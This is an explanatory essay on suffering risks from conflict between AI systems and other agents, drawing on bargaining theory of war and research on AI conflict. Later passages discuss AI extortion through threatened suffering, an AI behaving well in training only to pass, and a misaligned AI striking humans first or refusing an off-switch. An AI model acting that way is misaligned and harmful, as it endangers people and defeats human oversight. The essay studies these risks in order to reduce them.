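# How conflict between agents could cause extreme suffering, and which dispositions raise or lower the risk

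## What is a suffering risk, and how could conflict cause one?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The idea comes from a small group of writers on ethics and the long-term future. Tomasik (2011) argued in *Risks of astronomical future suffering* that if humanity spreads through space, total suffering will probably increase. Later writers have asked what might cause that increase.

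Conflict is one possible cause. Powerful agents (AI systems, people, governments, companies) may want incompatible things and fail to reach a settlement, even when one would have left them all better off. If the dispute involves threats, punishment or cruelty, and the agents have enough technology, this failure could cause suffering on that scale. How often this happens, and how badly it goes, depends partly on the agents' dispositions, meaning their stable tendencies to act in certain ways, such as threatening, retaliating or letting a grievance drop. Nobody yet knows which mix of dispositions is safest.

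Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, require suffering that is severe and vastly exceeds everything in Earth's history. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, instead requires suffering that is significant relative to the suffering one should expect in the future, counting only the part that somebody could influence. The two thresholds could give different answers if the future holds a great deal of suffering anyway, but both are very high. Farmers slaughtered about 68 billion animals in 2012, according to a United Nations estimate that Sotala and Gloor cite, yet Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, excludes even factory farming because an s-risk would have to exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

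Numbers like that are only possible if the future contains far more minds than the present does. Sotala and Gloor cite estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds, presumably digital ones, and that humanity could reach tens of millions of galaxies. If a tiny fraction of such a population lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed that of all recorded atrocities combined. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer, and much of the worry depends on the answer.

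### How s-risks differ from extinction risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Most people who use the phrase have extinction in mind. Extinction leaves nobody to suffer afterwards, whereas the victims of an s-risk go on living. Sotala and Gloor draw the parallel with a single life. Having one's car stolen is endurable and death is terminal, but long torture followed by death is worse than either, and they call that degree of severity "hellish". They point to a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom rated some conditions, such as being unable to leave their bed, as worse than death. (These were judgments about conditions in prospect, as the two authors admit, and not reports from people living in them.)

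An s-risk is not necessarily worse than extinction. Althaus and Gloor imagine an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones, or one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones. They count the event as an s-risk because the suffering is enormous in absolute terms, but not as an existential risk, because most people would still consider the future as a whole very good.

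Sotala and Gloor separate three outcomes. In an astronomical suffering outcome, some fraction of the population suffers terribly at some time, and that fraction includes so many people that their suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a net suffering outcome, people whose lives are mostly suffering outnumber, at some time, those whose lives are mostly happy. In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the balance is negative across everyone who will ever live. A classical utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, might accept an astronomical suffering outcome if it came with much more happiness, but would never accept the pan-generational kind. Somebody who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for torture would reject all three.

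Reducing one risk can also increase another, which is partly why Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, insists on weighing suffering and extinction together. Althaus and Gloor give the example of disaster shelters. Shelters make human survival more likely, but the society that rebuilds after a catastrophe might have worse values and fiercer arms races than ours. Sotala and Gloor prefer to look for measures that lower one risk without raising the other, since people with very different values could support them.

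### Deliberate, incidental and natural suffering

Baumann's classification, the usual one, sorts s-risks by cause. An agential s-risk arises when an agent intends the harm. An incidental s-risk arises when an agent's most efficient way of pursuing some other goal involves suffering, and the agent either does not care or is unwilling to use a less efficient method to avoid it. A natural s-risk arises without the involvement of a powerful agent. Wild animals suffering on a great many planets would be a natural s-risk, but the same suffering would be incidental if people had carried the wildlife there. Baumann finds natural s-risks the least worrying because nobody has found life elsewhere and he sees no reason to expect a new natural source of suffering.

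Sotala and Gloor organise the field around superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and describe three ways it might cause an s-risk. It might build worker programs that feel pain because pain is an efficient means of control ("suffering subroutines"). It might run simulations detailed enough to contain conscious beings and mistreat them ("mind crime", a term of Bostrom's). Or it might pursue a goal that almost matches human values but has a flaw that ruins the result. Painful worker programs are incidental in Baumann's terms. Mind crime is also incidental if an AI simulates people to learn psychology and is indifferent to their pain, but not if it simulates them to blackmail somebody, because it then needs them to be in pain.

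Many agential scenarios involve no conflict. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes the "near miss", where developers try to make an AI care about preventing suffering, but an error reverses the sign of that goal. An AI whose goals have nothing to do with suffering could not fail in quite this way. A similar error happened with low stakes when OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, and a bug trained it to produce them instead.

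### A dispute over 100

Suppose two agents, A and B, contest a resource worth 100 to each. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning the resource and loses 20 whoever wins, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each on average. If they divide the resource instead, both do better than by fighting as long as each gets more than 30, which means A's share can be anything between 30 and 70. This interval is called the bargaining range. Its width, 40, equals the total that the two sides would lose by fighting.

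A fight between A and B would be a costly conflict because both would prefer some other available outcome. People, firms and states often end up in such fights, even though fighting looks like a mistake.

The numbers measure only what A and B care about, so they don't count the torture of a third party during the fight unless A or B minds it. A settlement could also lead to suffering, since A and B could divide the resource equally and each use workers who suffer to exploit its half. That would be an incidental s-risk without any conflict. Conflict matters because it gives agents reasons to create suffering that they would not otherwise have, and the literature describes four ways it can do so.

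### Four routes from conflict to suffering

**Threats that somebody carries out.** A threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it complies, even though carrying it out would leave the threatener somewhat worse off. Suppose B cares about suffering and A does not. A can threaten to create large numbers of minds in pain unless B gives way, hoping to get a larger share of the 100. Sotala and Gloor list this as a path to mind crime, and Althaus and Gloor think the tactic suits conflicts between a compassionate side and an indifferent one. Neither side needs to want suffering for its own sake. A wants the resource and would prefer that B give in at once, but the suffering happens if B refuses and A carries out the threat.

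B's compassion makes this route possible. If B did not mind suffering, A would have to threaten something else. Sotala and Gloor raise this problem when they discuss giving an AI a simple fallback goal as a safety measure, in case its main goal fails. They warn that if the fallback goal were to reduce suffering, then in a world with several superintelligences, the others would have an incentive to create suffering as leverage.

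Some harm is **punishment valued for itself**. DiGiovanni notes that people commonly feel that those who break basic moral rules deserve to suffer, beyond whatever would deter or reform them, and that this feeling is apparent throughout history. That makes it less likely to fade with time. After a war, each side has people it wants to punish. Unlike with a threat, compliance need not end the suffering. If A hurts B only to get a larger share, A has no reason to continue once B yields, but if A believes that B deserves to suffer, B's surrender may only make the punishment easier to carry out. Death now limits how long a person can be punished, but Sotala and Gloor imagine a civilisation that keeps its criminals alive indefinitely to torture them.

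**Cruelty as a goal.** Some people enjoy hurting others. Sotala and Gloor mention the Roman games and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that punished dissent and even impure thoughts with what amounted to torture. Such people are a minority, but Baumann and DiGiovanni both worry about the ones who reach power. Sadism correlates with narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism, and DiGiovanni infers that people who want others to suffer may be unusually good at manipulation and drawn to high office. Baumann argues that extreme conflict tends to reinforce sadism, tribalism and the wish for retribution, so a war that began over territory can end with leaders and soldiers who want the other side to suffer.

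**Conflict can harm bystanders as a by-product.** Combatants suffer, and so do any sentient beings that they use or that get in their way. DiGiovanni gives an example that depends on advanced technology. A civilisation that fears a harmful encounter with another might simulate the evolution of many possible rivals to learn how they would behave, and sufficiently detailed simulations would contain generations of suffering creatures. Rivalry can also push agents to cause suffering they would otherwise avoid. Sotala and Gloor borrow from the essayist Scott Alexander the observation that competitors in an arms race must often give up something they value or lose to somebody who will. For example, if painless worker programs run slightly slower than suffering ones, an agent might accept the delay in peacetime but not in a race. Under Baumann's classification, this suffering is incidental, even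 though the conflict helped to cause it.

How much suffering this last route could cause depends on how easily suffering arises. If simple algorithms can suffer, an indifferent agent will produce huge numbers of sufferers without noticing. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has proposed, by-product suffering may be less common. The other three routes do not depend on suffering arising by accident, because an agent that wants minds in pain, for leverage or revenge, will build minds that can feel it.

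### What a disposition can change

Suppose somebody could choose the dispositions of A and B. Making them less likely to fight seems the obvious aim, but it is only one of three. A disposition can change how often conflict occurs. It can change the kind of conflict, in the sense of how likely a conflict is to involve deliberate suffering. And it can change the scale of that suffering when it comes. As a rough sum, the expected amount of deliberate suffering per dispute is the probability of conflict, times the probability that a conflict involves deliberate suffering, times the average amount in the conflicts that do. (By-product suffering is extra.)

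An example with invented numbers shows why it matters to separate how often agents fight from how much suffering their fights cause. Suppose quarrelsome agents fight in 10% of their disputes, 10% of those fights involve deliberately inflicted suffering, and each fight that does causes 100 units of it. The expected amount per dispute is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1 unit. Suppose sterner agents deter most rivals through a reputation for terrible reprisals. They fight in only 2% of disputes, but half of those fights involve deliberately inflicted suffering, and the amount is 1,000 units, so the expected amount per dispute is 0.02 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 10 units. The stern agents fight one fifth as often but cause ten times as much suffering, so on these numbers someone who only counted fights would be wrong to prefer them. The real values are unknown.

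Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works mainly on s-risks, look for *s-risk-conducive properties* in AI systems. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* uses this term for properties that would make a transformative AI system (one powerful enough to remake society) more likely to contribute to an s-risk by starting or escalating conflict. CLR is chiefly concerned with suffering that AI systems create deliberately while in conflict with each other. This covers the first three routes but leaves out most of the fourth.

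Taylor sorts the properties into three classes. The first is dangerous capabilities, such as autonomy and the ability to fight on a large scale. CLR does not plan to test for these itself in the near future, because other organisations already do. The second is missing capabilities, meaning abilities the AI lacks that would have helped it avoid or calm a conflict. For example, an AI might be unable to find a settlement that suits everyone in a messy situation with many parties, or to design safeguards such as surrogate goals. Surrogate goals are added goals that draw threats away from what the AI really values and are harmless if frustrated.

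The remaining class is propensities, which are the main focus of the rest of the subject. Taylor lists tendencies to make large threats, to escalate, and to impose or recommend excessive punishments. She also lists preferences, including spite (wanting to frustrate what others want), vengefulness (spite towards those believed to have done wrong) and a taste for risk. An AI has such a preference only if it chooses actions that it believes will bring about the preferred result, and does so across a wide range of contexts, including ones unlike its training, so a chatbot being nasty in one conversation does not qualify.

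In the example of the dispute over 100, an inability to find settlements mainly raises the frequency of conflict, while dangerous capabilities mainly raise its scale. Propensities can affect all three quantities, and not always in the same direction. Taylor asks for properties that *robustly* make s-risks more likely, and it is often hard to tell whether a trait meets that standard. There is no sharp line between punitiveness, the tendency to punish out of proportion, and norm enforcement and deterrence, which she regards as desirable. She leaves open whether training an AI to resist exploitation would also make it more punitive. She is also unsure whether goals and preferences are the right way to describe future powerful AI systems.

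### How likely is any of this?

The few estimates of s-risks are qualitative. Sotala and Gloor say that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in both severity and probability, but give no number for either. They argue that better technology does not reliably reduce suffering, since better ships made the Atlantic slave trade possible and industrial methods made factory farming possible. They also argue that competition can force everybody into an outcome nobody wants, and that a good future may need many things to go right at once, while a single failure could be enough to spoil it.

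Althaus and Gloor also argue that although each particular scenario for astronomical suffering may be improbable, there are many scenarios and only one has to occur. The logic is sound, but the total risk still depends on how probable each scenario is. Twenty independent scenarios with a 1% chance each give an 18% chance that at least one occurs, while twenty with a 0.01% chance each give 0.2%. The scenarios are also not independent, since most of them require the same conditions, such as space settlement and a powerful agent that does not care about suffering. The argument shows that it is a mistake to dismiss s-risks just because each scenario sounds far-fetched, but it does not establish their total probability.

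In their essay, Althaus and Gloor report that prominent members of the effective altruism movement told them privately that they expected future happiness to exceed future suffering by a million to one. Althaus and Gloor find this far too optimistic, given how little anyone knows about the distant future. But even that ratio is compatible with an s-risk. If we read it as a ratio of lives, a future with 10³⁵ happy beings would contain 10²⁹ unhappy ones, ten thousand times as many as in their own example of an s-risk.

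This explains some of the apparent disagreement. DiGiovanni, who takes s-risks seriously, writes that the *worst* ones seem much less likely than human extinction. Sotala and Gloor's claim covers a broader class, including futures where only a small fraction of an immense population suffers, so both could be right. Baumann considers natural s-risks less likely than the other types but does not otherwise rank them by probability, and he warns that his examples are informed guesses. The Center for Reducing Suffering, which published his typology, says only that the probability is not negligible. Nearly all of this work comes from people who chose the topic because they thought it important, and those who think it negligible have mostly not written papers to say so. Any apparent consensus should therefore be treated with caution.

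DiGiovanni reports two general doubts about s-risks from Brauner and Grosse-Holz: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have better things to do with the future than cause suffering. Ben West, whom Sotala and Gloor quote, makes the second point by saying that people are "not evil, just lazy". He argues that they keep animals in factory farms because that is the cheapest way to get meat, and will stop when meat grown from cells becomes cheaper. Carl Shulman argues that if pleasure and pain take about the same energy to produce, even a slight general preference for pleasure would leave more happiness than suffering in the universe.

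These are good arguments, but they apply to some routes more than others. West's is strongest against by-product suffering, where the agent would use a painless method if it required no more resources. It is much weaker against threats, because an agent making a threat needs the harm to be real, so even an easy painless substitute would be useless. Shulman's argument concerns the balance between happiness and suffering, so it counts against net suffering outcomes but not astronomical ones. Sotala and Gloor suggest that deliberately creating suffering, as a means of extortion, makes astronomical suffering more likely. A dispute could also cause a great deal of suffering even if neither side wanted any.

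The careers organisation 80,000 Hours seems to take a middle position. In July 2026 its site listed s-risks as an "emerging priority" and included loss of control over AI and war between great powers among its core problems. Priorities depend on more than probability, so this is only weak evidence of how likely its staff think these risks are.

The most important doubt about conflict in particular is whether highly capable agents would fight at all. The objection is that a superintelligent A and B can both see that 50 each is better than 30 each, and they are much cleverer than we are, so they will surely find a way to settle. The Center on Long-Term Risk takes this objection seriously in a post on its research into multi-agent systems. The group believes that several agential s-risks are among the largest s-risks in expectation, meaning probability multiplied by size, so each could still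 be quite improbable. It concedes that "some very smart people disagree" and does not claim to have made the full case.

CLR grants that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate, and that people with trustworthy AI assistants would be better placed than anyone today to work on the problem of conflict. But attempts to make AI trustworthy may fail before such assistants exist. Even if they succeed, early AI systems will have to bargain with each other, perhaps in a hurry, over the design of their successors, and could lock in bad habits. Greater intelligence would not obviously prevent conflict either. Of the five causes of conflict that CLR lists, only one is a lack of interest in agreement or a wish to do harm. The other four, which include uncertainty about an opponent's strength and promises that no one has reason to believe, can cause catastrophic conflict even between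 AI systems that each faithfully do what their own people want.

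## Why do agents fight when both would gain by settling?

In the dispute over 100, any split that gives A and B more than 30 each is better for both than fighting, and both can see this. The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the same numbers, in dollars, to ask why states go to war. Suppose A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B the fractions a and b of the prize. Then both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. Such settlements exist if fighting costs anything at all. This assumes only that there is some true probability that A would win, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the two can divide the prize as finely as they like.

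Many familiar explanations of war do not explain why the two sides fail to settle. The lack of a world government explains why states are able to fight, but not why they pass up a settlement that both would prefer. Another explanation is that each side expected to gain more from the war than it would lose, but both could still have expected more from a settlement. Fearon finds two explanations convincing. One side may know something that the other does not and have a reason to hide it, or the sides may be unable to commit to a deal. He thinks a third explanation, that the prize cannot be divided, is logically sound but rarely important.

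In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better. He considers agents that always choose the action they expect to serve their goals best. He argues that if such agents end up in a costly conflict, the cause must be private information, an inability to commit, or miscoordination, where peaceful outcomes are available but the agents fail to aim at the same one. His argument that the list is complete is informal, and he sets aside a few edge cases that he finds implausible. It also assumes that every party prefers some settlement to fighting, so it doesn't cover agents that want to harm their opponents strongly enough to fight for that reason alone.

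### Private information

Suppose A does not know how much a fight would cost B. The cost is either 5 or 40, while A's own cost is still 20 and each side still wins half the time. A tough B, with a cost of 5, expects 45 from fighting and accepts no less than that. A weak B, with a cost of 40, expects 10 and accepts no less than 10. A makes a single offer, which B either takes or answers with war. (Assume B takes an offer that exactly matches what it expects from fighting.)

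If A offers 45, either kind of B accepts and A keeps 55. If A offers 10, a weak B accepts and A keeps 90, but a tough B fights, and a fight is worth 30 to A. If B is weak with probability q, the low offer is worth 90q + 30(1 − q) = 30 + 60q to A, which exceeds 55 when q is greater than 5/12, or about 42%.

So if B is equally likely to be tough or weak, A does best to offer 10, and war follows half the time. A knows the odds and is right to take the gamble, but when it fails, A gets 30 on average where it could have kept 55 and left B no worse off. A higher cost of war would make A more careful. If A's cost were 60 instead of 20, the low offer would be its best choice only when q exceeded 65%. Fearon proves more generally that when B's cost can take any value in a range and A's own costs are low enough, A's best demand always carries some risk of war.

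A would learn nothing by asking B whether it is tough, because a weak B would gain 35 by passing for a tough one and so would give the same answer. In Fearon's model, letting B make an announcement at no loss to itself changes neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided that A does not choose its demands at random. Fearon thinks something like this happened in July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

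To be believed, B must do something that a weak B would be unwilling to do, such as mobilise its army. But the most convincing actions are often convincing because they risk a war.

Strong parties can also have a reason to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were nearly certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it just announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder. So Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

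Private information does not fully explain why agents fight, though. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their military chances when an opponent stands firm in a crisis, if the opponent might know something they don't. Fearon says he knows of no clear case in which leaders did this. He takes this as a sign that disagreements about strength may owe more to the limits of human reasoning than to private information.

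Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that uncertainty is a poor explanation of long wars. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. In some cases, learning about the opponent makes war more likely. In 1939, British leaders became increasingly sure that Hitler wanted more than they were willing to give.

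### Deals that nobody can guarantee

Even when both sides know everything relevant about each other, they may still fight if one of them would have a reason to break any deal they made.

Indivisible prizes are the simplest case. Suppose the prize worth 100 is a holy site that only one side can hold. A and B could toss a coin for it. Before the toss, this is worth 50 to each, which is better than the 30 each expects from war. But once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing and still expects 30 from fighting, so it fights unless something binds it to the result. Powell concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem. A lottery with the same odds as the war would avoid the destruction, so a better outcome always exists, and the difficulty is making the loser accept the result. Mafia families have apparently managed this, since Fearon mentions that they avoided wars by drawing lots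 for construction contracts.

An advantage to striking first causes a similar problem. Suppose whichever side attacks by surprise wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth 75 − 20 = 55, so each side must get at least 55 from the peace or it will be tempted to attack, but they have only 100 to divide. Both would prefer 50 each to attacking at the same moment, which is worth 30 each, but neither can trust the other to keep to an even split. Fearon doubts that this often causes wars by itself. European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in attacking first, but until then they had stayed at peace with the same weapons. He thinks the advantage mostly narrows the range of stable settlements, which makes other problems more dangerous.

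He and Powell take the case of a shift in power most seriously. Suppose the resource yields 100 this year, 100 next year, and nothing after that. Each side loses 20 by fighting a war, and the winner gets everything from then on. A has an 80% chance of winning this year but only a 10% chance next year, because B is growing quickly.

If A attacks now, it expects 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140, and B expects 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20. Both would prefer to split the yield 80–20 in both years, which would give A 160 and B 40. But next year B will expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 from fighting, so it will have no reason to settle for 20, and A can get at most 30. A therefore attacks now, because even if B hands over the entire 100 this year, peace gives A at most 130, which is less than the 140 it expects from war.

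A attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept once B is strong, not because it thinks B will attack later. Both sides understand each other perfectly, and B would gladly promise to be generous next year, but A has no reason to believe that promise.

Powell gives a general condition under which a shift in power is large and sudden enough to make war unavoidable. The rising side's gain in what it can secure by force must be larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what each side can secure by fighting now. In the example, the amount B can secure rises from 20 to 70, a gain of 50, while the surplus is 200 − 140 − 20 = 40. If A's chance of winning fell only to 30%, B's gain would be 30 and peace would be possible, though it would still depend on how the two bargained next year.

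The shift in power can also come from the bargain itself. In 1939 Stalin wanted some small Finnish islands to help defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the two countries went to war, though neither seems to have wanted to. A rising power can sometimes solve this problem by giving up some of its new strength, as European states used to do by allowing their rivals compensating gains. German fear of Russia's growth made Berlin more willing to risk war in 1914, but Fearon does not think that it caused the war alone.

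### Miscoordination and chance

The remaining explanation for fighting is miscoordination. If both sides prefer the same outcome and only need to know that the other will choose it too, talking should be enough, and Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail at this. Coordination is harder when each side prefers a different settlement. A might hold out for a 60–40 split and B for 40–60, each expecting the other to give way, even though both would prefer the other's proposal to war. Clever agents can make this mistake if they are unsure what the other will do, and it is most dangerous when they have already bound themselves to incompatible demands.

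We can't tell from these mechanisms which disputes will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. In the example of the uncertain cost, whether A's low offer leads to war depends on whether B is tough, and A would have made a different offer if it had known that B was. This limits the theory's use for predicting a given war, but it can still help us compare dispositions or designs by showing what raises the odds.

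### Could capable AI systems solve this themselves?

The best reason to doubt that AI systems would fight is that they might come close to showing each other directly what they would accept, which human leaders cannot do. Clifton describes several ways they could do this. Two AI systems could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other's code. They could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement (sometimes called a "value handshake"). Or they could make conditional commitments, in which each binds itself to cooperate if it can see that the other has done the same.

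These would solve the examples above. Copies of A and B could meet on a sealed computer and report back only that B's cost is 5, and A would then offer 45. In the power shift, A and B could build a successor that enforces the 80–20 split in both years, so B could no longer break it.

Sometimes A can learn whether B is tough merely because B is able to prove it. Suppose B can prove to A, for free, how much it would lose by fighting. A tough B will do so if it gains even slightly from being recognised, so A can infer that a B that offers no proof is weak. Economists call this "unravelling", and Clifton traces it to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom. It can fail if the proof would also give away something else. For example, if B's strength depends on a secret weapon that A could counter if it knew about it, even a tough B may prefer to stay silent.

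Conditional disclosure deals with that, because B reveals its strength only if A first binds itself to settle on certain terms and not to exploit what it learns. According to Clifton, his 2022 paper with DiGiovanni found that agents that can disclose and commit in this way always have an efficient equilibrium available. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy, and it is efficient if there is no other outcome that every agent would prefer. Clifton also cites Kalai and colleagues (2010), who showed that when there is no private information, agents that can make conditional commitments and use a shared random device can reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone.

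Both results show only that a peaceful equilibrium exists for agents with these abilities. AI systems may not have the abilities by the time they need them, and even if they do, they may choose a worse equilibrium.

Clifton gives three reasons why AI systems might still fight. One applies early in the development of AGI, when there are several rival systems. An opaque AI may know it could build a more transparent successor, but this could be slow and difficult, and a rival that spent the same time getting stronger might gain a decisive advantage. So even an AI that wants to be trustworthy may delay building the successor.

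An AI may also become able to start a destructive conflict before it can design a successor, read an opponent's code or foresee the disputes it will get into. Such an AI would not be much better than humans at solving problems of information and commitment, but it could do far more damage.

The third reason is that proof may take too much computation. A huge AI civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that others could learn it only by running computationally demanding simulations of what the civilisation would do. Even then, it may be hard to verify that the civilisation has disclosed its real information and not a decoy.

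The first two reasons apply only for a time, so they matter most if an early conflict is catastrophic or early decisions are hard to reverse. The third could apply indefinitely, but it is the hardest to assess because agents often need much less than full disclosure. In the example, A does not need to know B's exact cost, only whether it is closer to 5 or to 40. It is unknown whether such limited information would be enough in real disputes. Clifton does not put a probability on any of the three reasons.

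Another gap is that even agents with the same information may disagree. Fearon assumes that two rational agents who know the same facts will agree on the odds. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* points out that an agent's conclusions also depend on its priors, the beliefs it starts with. An AI system's priors could depend on incidental features of its training, or even on the random numbers used to start that training. One AI might then think its threat is credible while another, with the same evidence, thinks the threat is a bluff.

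Better disclosure and stronger commitments don't prevent miscoordination, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. They could reduce this risk with a fallback procedure for resolving conflicting demands, but they would still have to agree on the procedure.

### A little more credibility can make things worse

Clifton is not sure that we should make AI systems as good as possible at proving things and keeping promises. Perfect credibility and disclosure might eliminate these kinds of conflict, but a partial improvement could increase them, because the ability to commit to promises also lets an agent commit to threats.

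Suppose A can bind itself to hurt B unless B hands over 30, and that A would lose 20 by carrying out the threat. With probability c, B can verify that A is bound, and B gives in only if it can verify this. A's expected gain from making the threat is 30c − 20(1 − c), which is positive only when c is above 40%.

With c at 30%, A never makes the threat, so nobody gets hurt. At 50%, A makes the threat every time and carries it out half the time. At 100%, A still makes the threat every time but never carries it out, though B loses 30. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that B gives in to any threat it believes. But it shows that harm can rise before it falls as c increases, so an improvement that would be good if completed might be bad if we stopped halfway.

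Credibility can also help. In the power-shift example, a reliable promise by B would have prevented the war. A technique that let agents bind themselves to agreements but not to threats would avoid the problem, though nobody knows how to build one.

### Is it enough that each AI does what its people want?

Most work on AI safety aims at intent alignment, which means that an AI system tries to do what its human principal wants. If every AI were aligned in this sense, would that also prevent catastrophic conflict between them that none of the humans involved would endorse on reflection? This question leaves out people who sincerely want an unjust war, because better AI design cannot fix their motives.

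Torges compares the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The American and Soviet governments would both have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, and in that sense were roughly "aligned" with human values. They still came close to starting one. He argues that making Kennedy and Khrushchev superintelligent would not have guaranteed a good outcome, because some bargaining problems don't go away when the bargainers get smarter.

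The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) looks at how consultation could fail even if an aligned AI intends to check with its overseers before doing anything drastic. People might approve a design that later turns out to be unable to disclose information or make credible promises. The AI might unintentionally corrupt its overseers' judgment. Or a catastrophe might cut the AI off from its overseers, leaving it to act on a mistaken idea of what they want. AI systems might also escalate a dispute before any human has had time to understand it.

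In most of these cases the AI means well but lacks some ability, or misunderstands its principals' attitudes to bargaining and conflict. Good alignment work would probably fix some of these problems, but it is least likely to fix conflict between two AI systems that serve different people. If each system's principal wants 60% of a resource, both systems can be perfectly aligned and still fail to agree.

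We may not be able to leave this problem to aligned AI systems. Torges argues that they would first have to agree on a method for settling their disagreement, and since each method favours one side, they would have to bargain over the method too. He calls this "incompatibility problems all the way down". People with different ideas of fairness do often agree on a procedure, and Torges accepts that AI systems might reason their way to an agreement in the same way, but he sees no guarantee that their development will produce systems that do. Clifton's aim is more modest. He wants early aligned AI systems and their overseers to start out reasoning about bargaining well enough to improve later, without making a catastrophic commitment first.

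### Why developers might have to coordinate

According to Torges, the risk of incompatible standards is greatest when different developers build their AI systems separately. A system learns to cooperate with the kinds of opponents it meets in training, and another company's system may be quite different from those.

He supports this with evidence from people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students are usually between 42% and 48%. In the fifteen small-scale societies that Henrich and colleagues studied, they ranged from 25% to 57%. If somebody from a place where 25% is normal makes an offer to somebody who expects half, the offer may be rejected and both get nothing. Most studies find that people cooperate less with people from other cultures than with people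 from their own, but Torges considers this weak evidence, because people may simply distrust strangers. Findings about people also may not apply to AI systems. The comparison between societies does support the claim that agents can learn different standards of fairness, each of which works well among those who share it.

Torges thinks today's developers may be better placed to solve the problem than the AI systems that come after them, because they know less. A developer today cannot easily tell which bargaining standard would benefit it in the long run, but it knows that a catastrophic conflict would be terrible. So it has little to argue about and a strong reason to agree on something. Later agents, who know exactly what each proposal is worth to them, have more to disagree about. People are also unusually averse to losses, which may make them try harder to avoid a catastrophe.

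However, the argument requires developers to understand the problem well enough to work on it, but not well enough to tell who would gain from each solution. Companies might easily go straight from not caring about bargaining standards to caring about which one they get.

Developers could make separate systems compatible, for instance by agreeing on features of the training environment, or build a single system together. If every developer took part in a joint system, there would be no bargaining between AI systems. Torges thinks a joint system would be better for the world but sees at least weak reasons for developers to prefer separate ones. Either way, the developers have to agree on terms that favour some of them over others.

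He models this as a choice between two concerts, where two friends want to go together but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They end up at the same concert if one chooses first and the other sees the choice, but they may not if they choose at the same time. If they choose repeatedly, each may hold out for a while, hoping the other will give in. A close race between developers resembles the simultaneous version, because each fixes its design before seeing the other's. Coordination looks almost certain only when one developer is clearly ahead, and that developer may then be too powerful to need to bargain.

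Developers might also coordinate by accident. They might all adopt the same bargaining software because it performs well, or keep adjusting their systems after small failures until the systems cooperate. Such adjustment would work only if enough small failures happened before a large one.

### When an AI does not do what its people want

A misaligned AI that gets into conflicts could produce an outcome worse than extinction, so it may be worth making an AI less prone to conflict even if we cannot align it. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore also asks whether intent alignment is necessary for reducing conflict. One idea is that rough changes to an AI's early training could keep it from acquiring spite or a taste for risk. These changes would have to take effect before the AI understands that it is being trained and starts behaving well just to pass. Nobody has shown that this would work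 on a highly capable system.

A misaligned AI could also fight humans. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours and whose power is roughly comparable. (If one side is vastly stronger, it loses almost nothing by fighting, and the theory explains little.) He concludes that such a war is relatively likely because the usual causes of war would be especially strong.

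One of these causes is disagreement about who would win. It is hard to predict from test scores how an AI would do in a war, and there is no record of earlier wars between humans and AI. This uncertainty alone doesn't make the two sides disagree, because both could be equally unsure and still agree on the odds. Goldstein recognises this, and adds that humans and AI may reason from evidence in different ways and that many people will be overconfident because they think of AI as a docile tool. The AI may also know more than we do, since it could study thousands of years of human warfare and we would have no similar record of the AI.

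His argument from power shifts seems stronger. AI systems tend to improve as developers add data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may also speed up their own improvement. Humans would then be like the declining side in the two-year example, which wants to attack early because it is losing power. An AI that expected such an attack would have a reason to attack first. Some of the obvious compromises would also shift power. An AI that agreed to an off-switch would be weaker in every later negotiation, and so would humans if they let the AI improve itself even a little. Like the Finns in 1939, each side would have reason to refuse a small concession because of what might follow.

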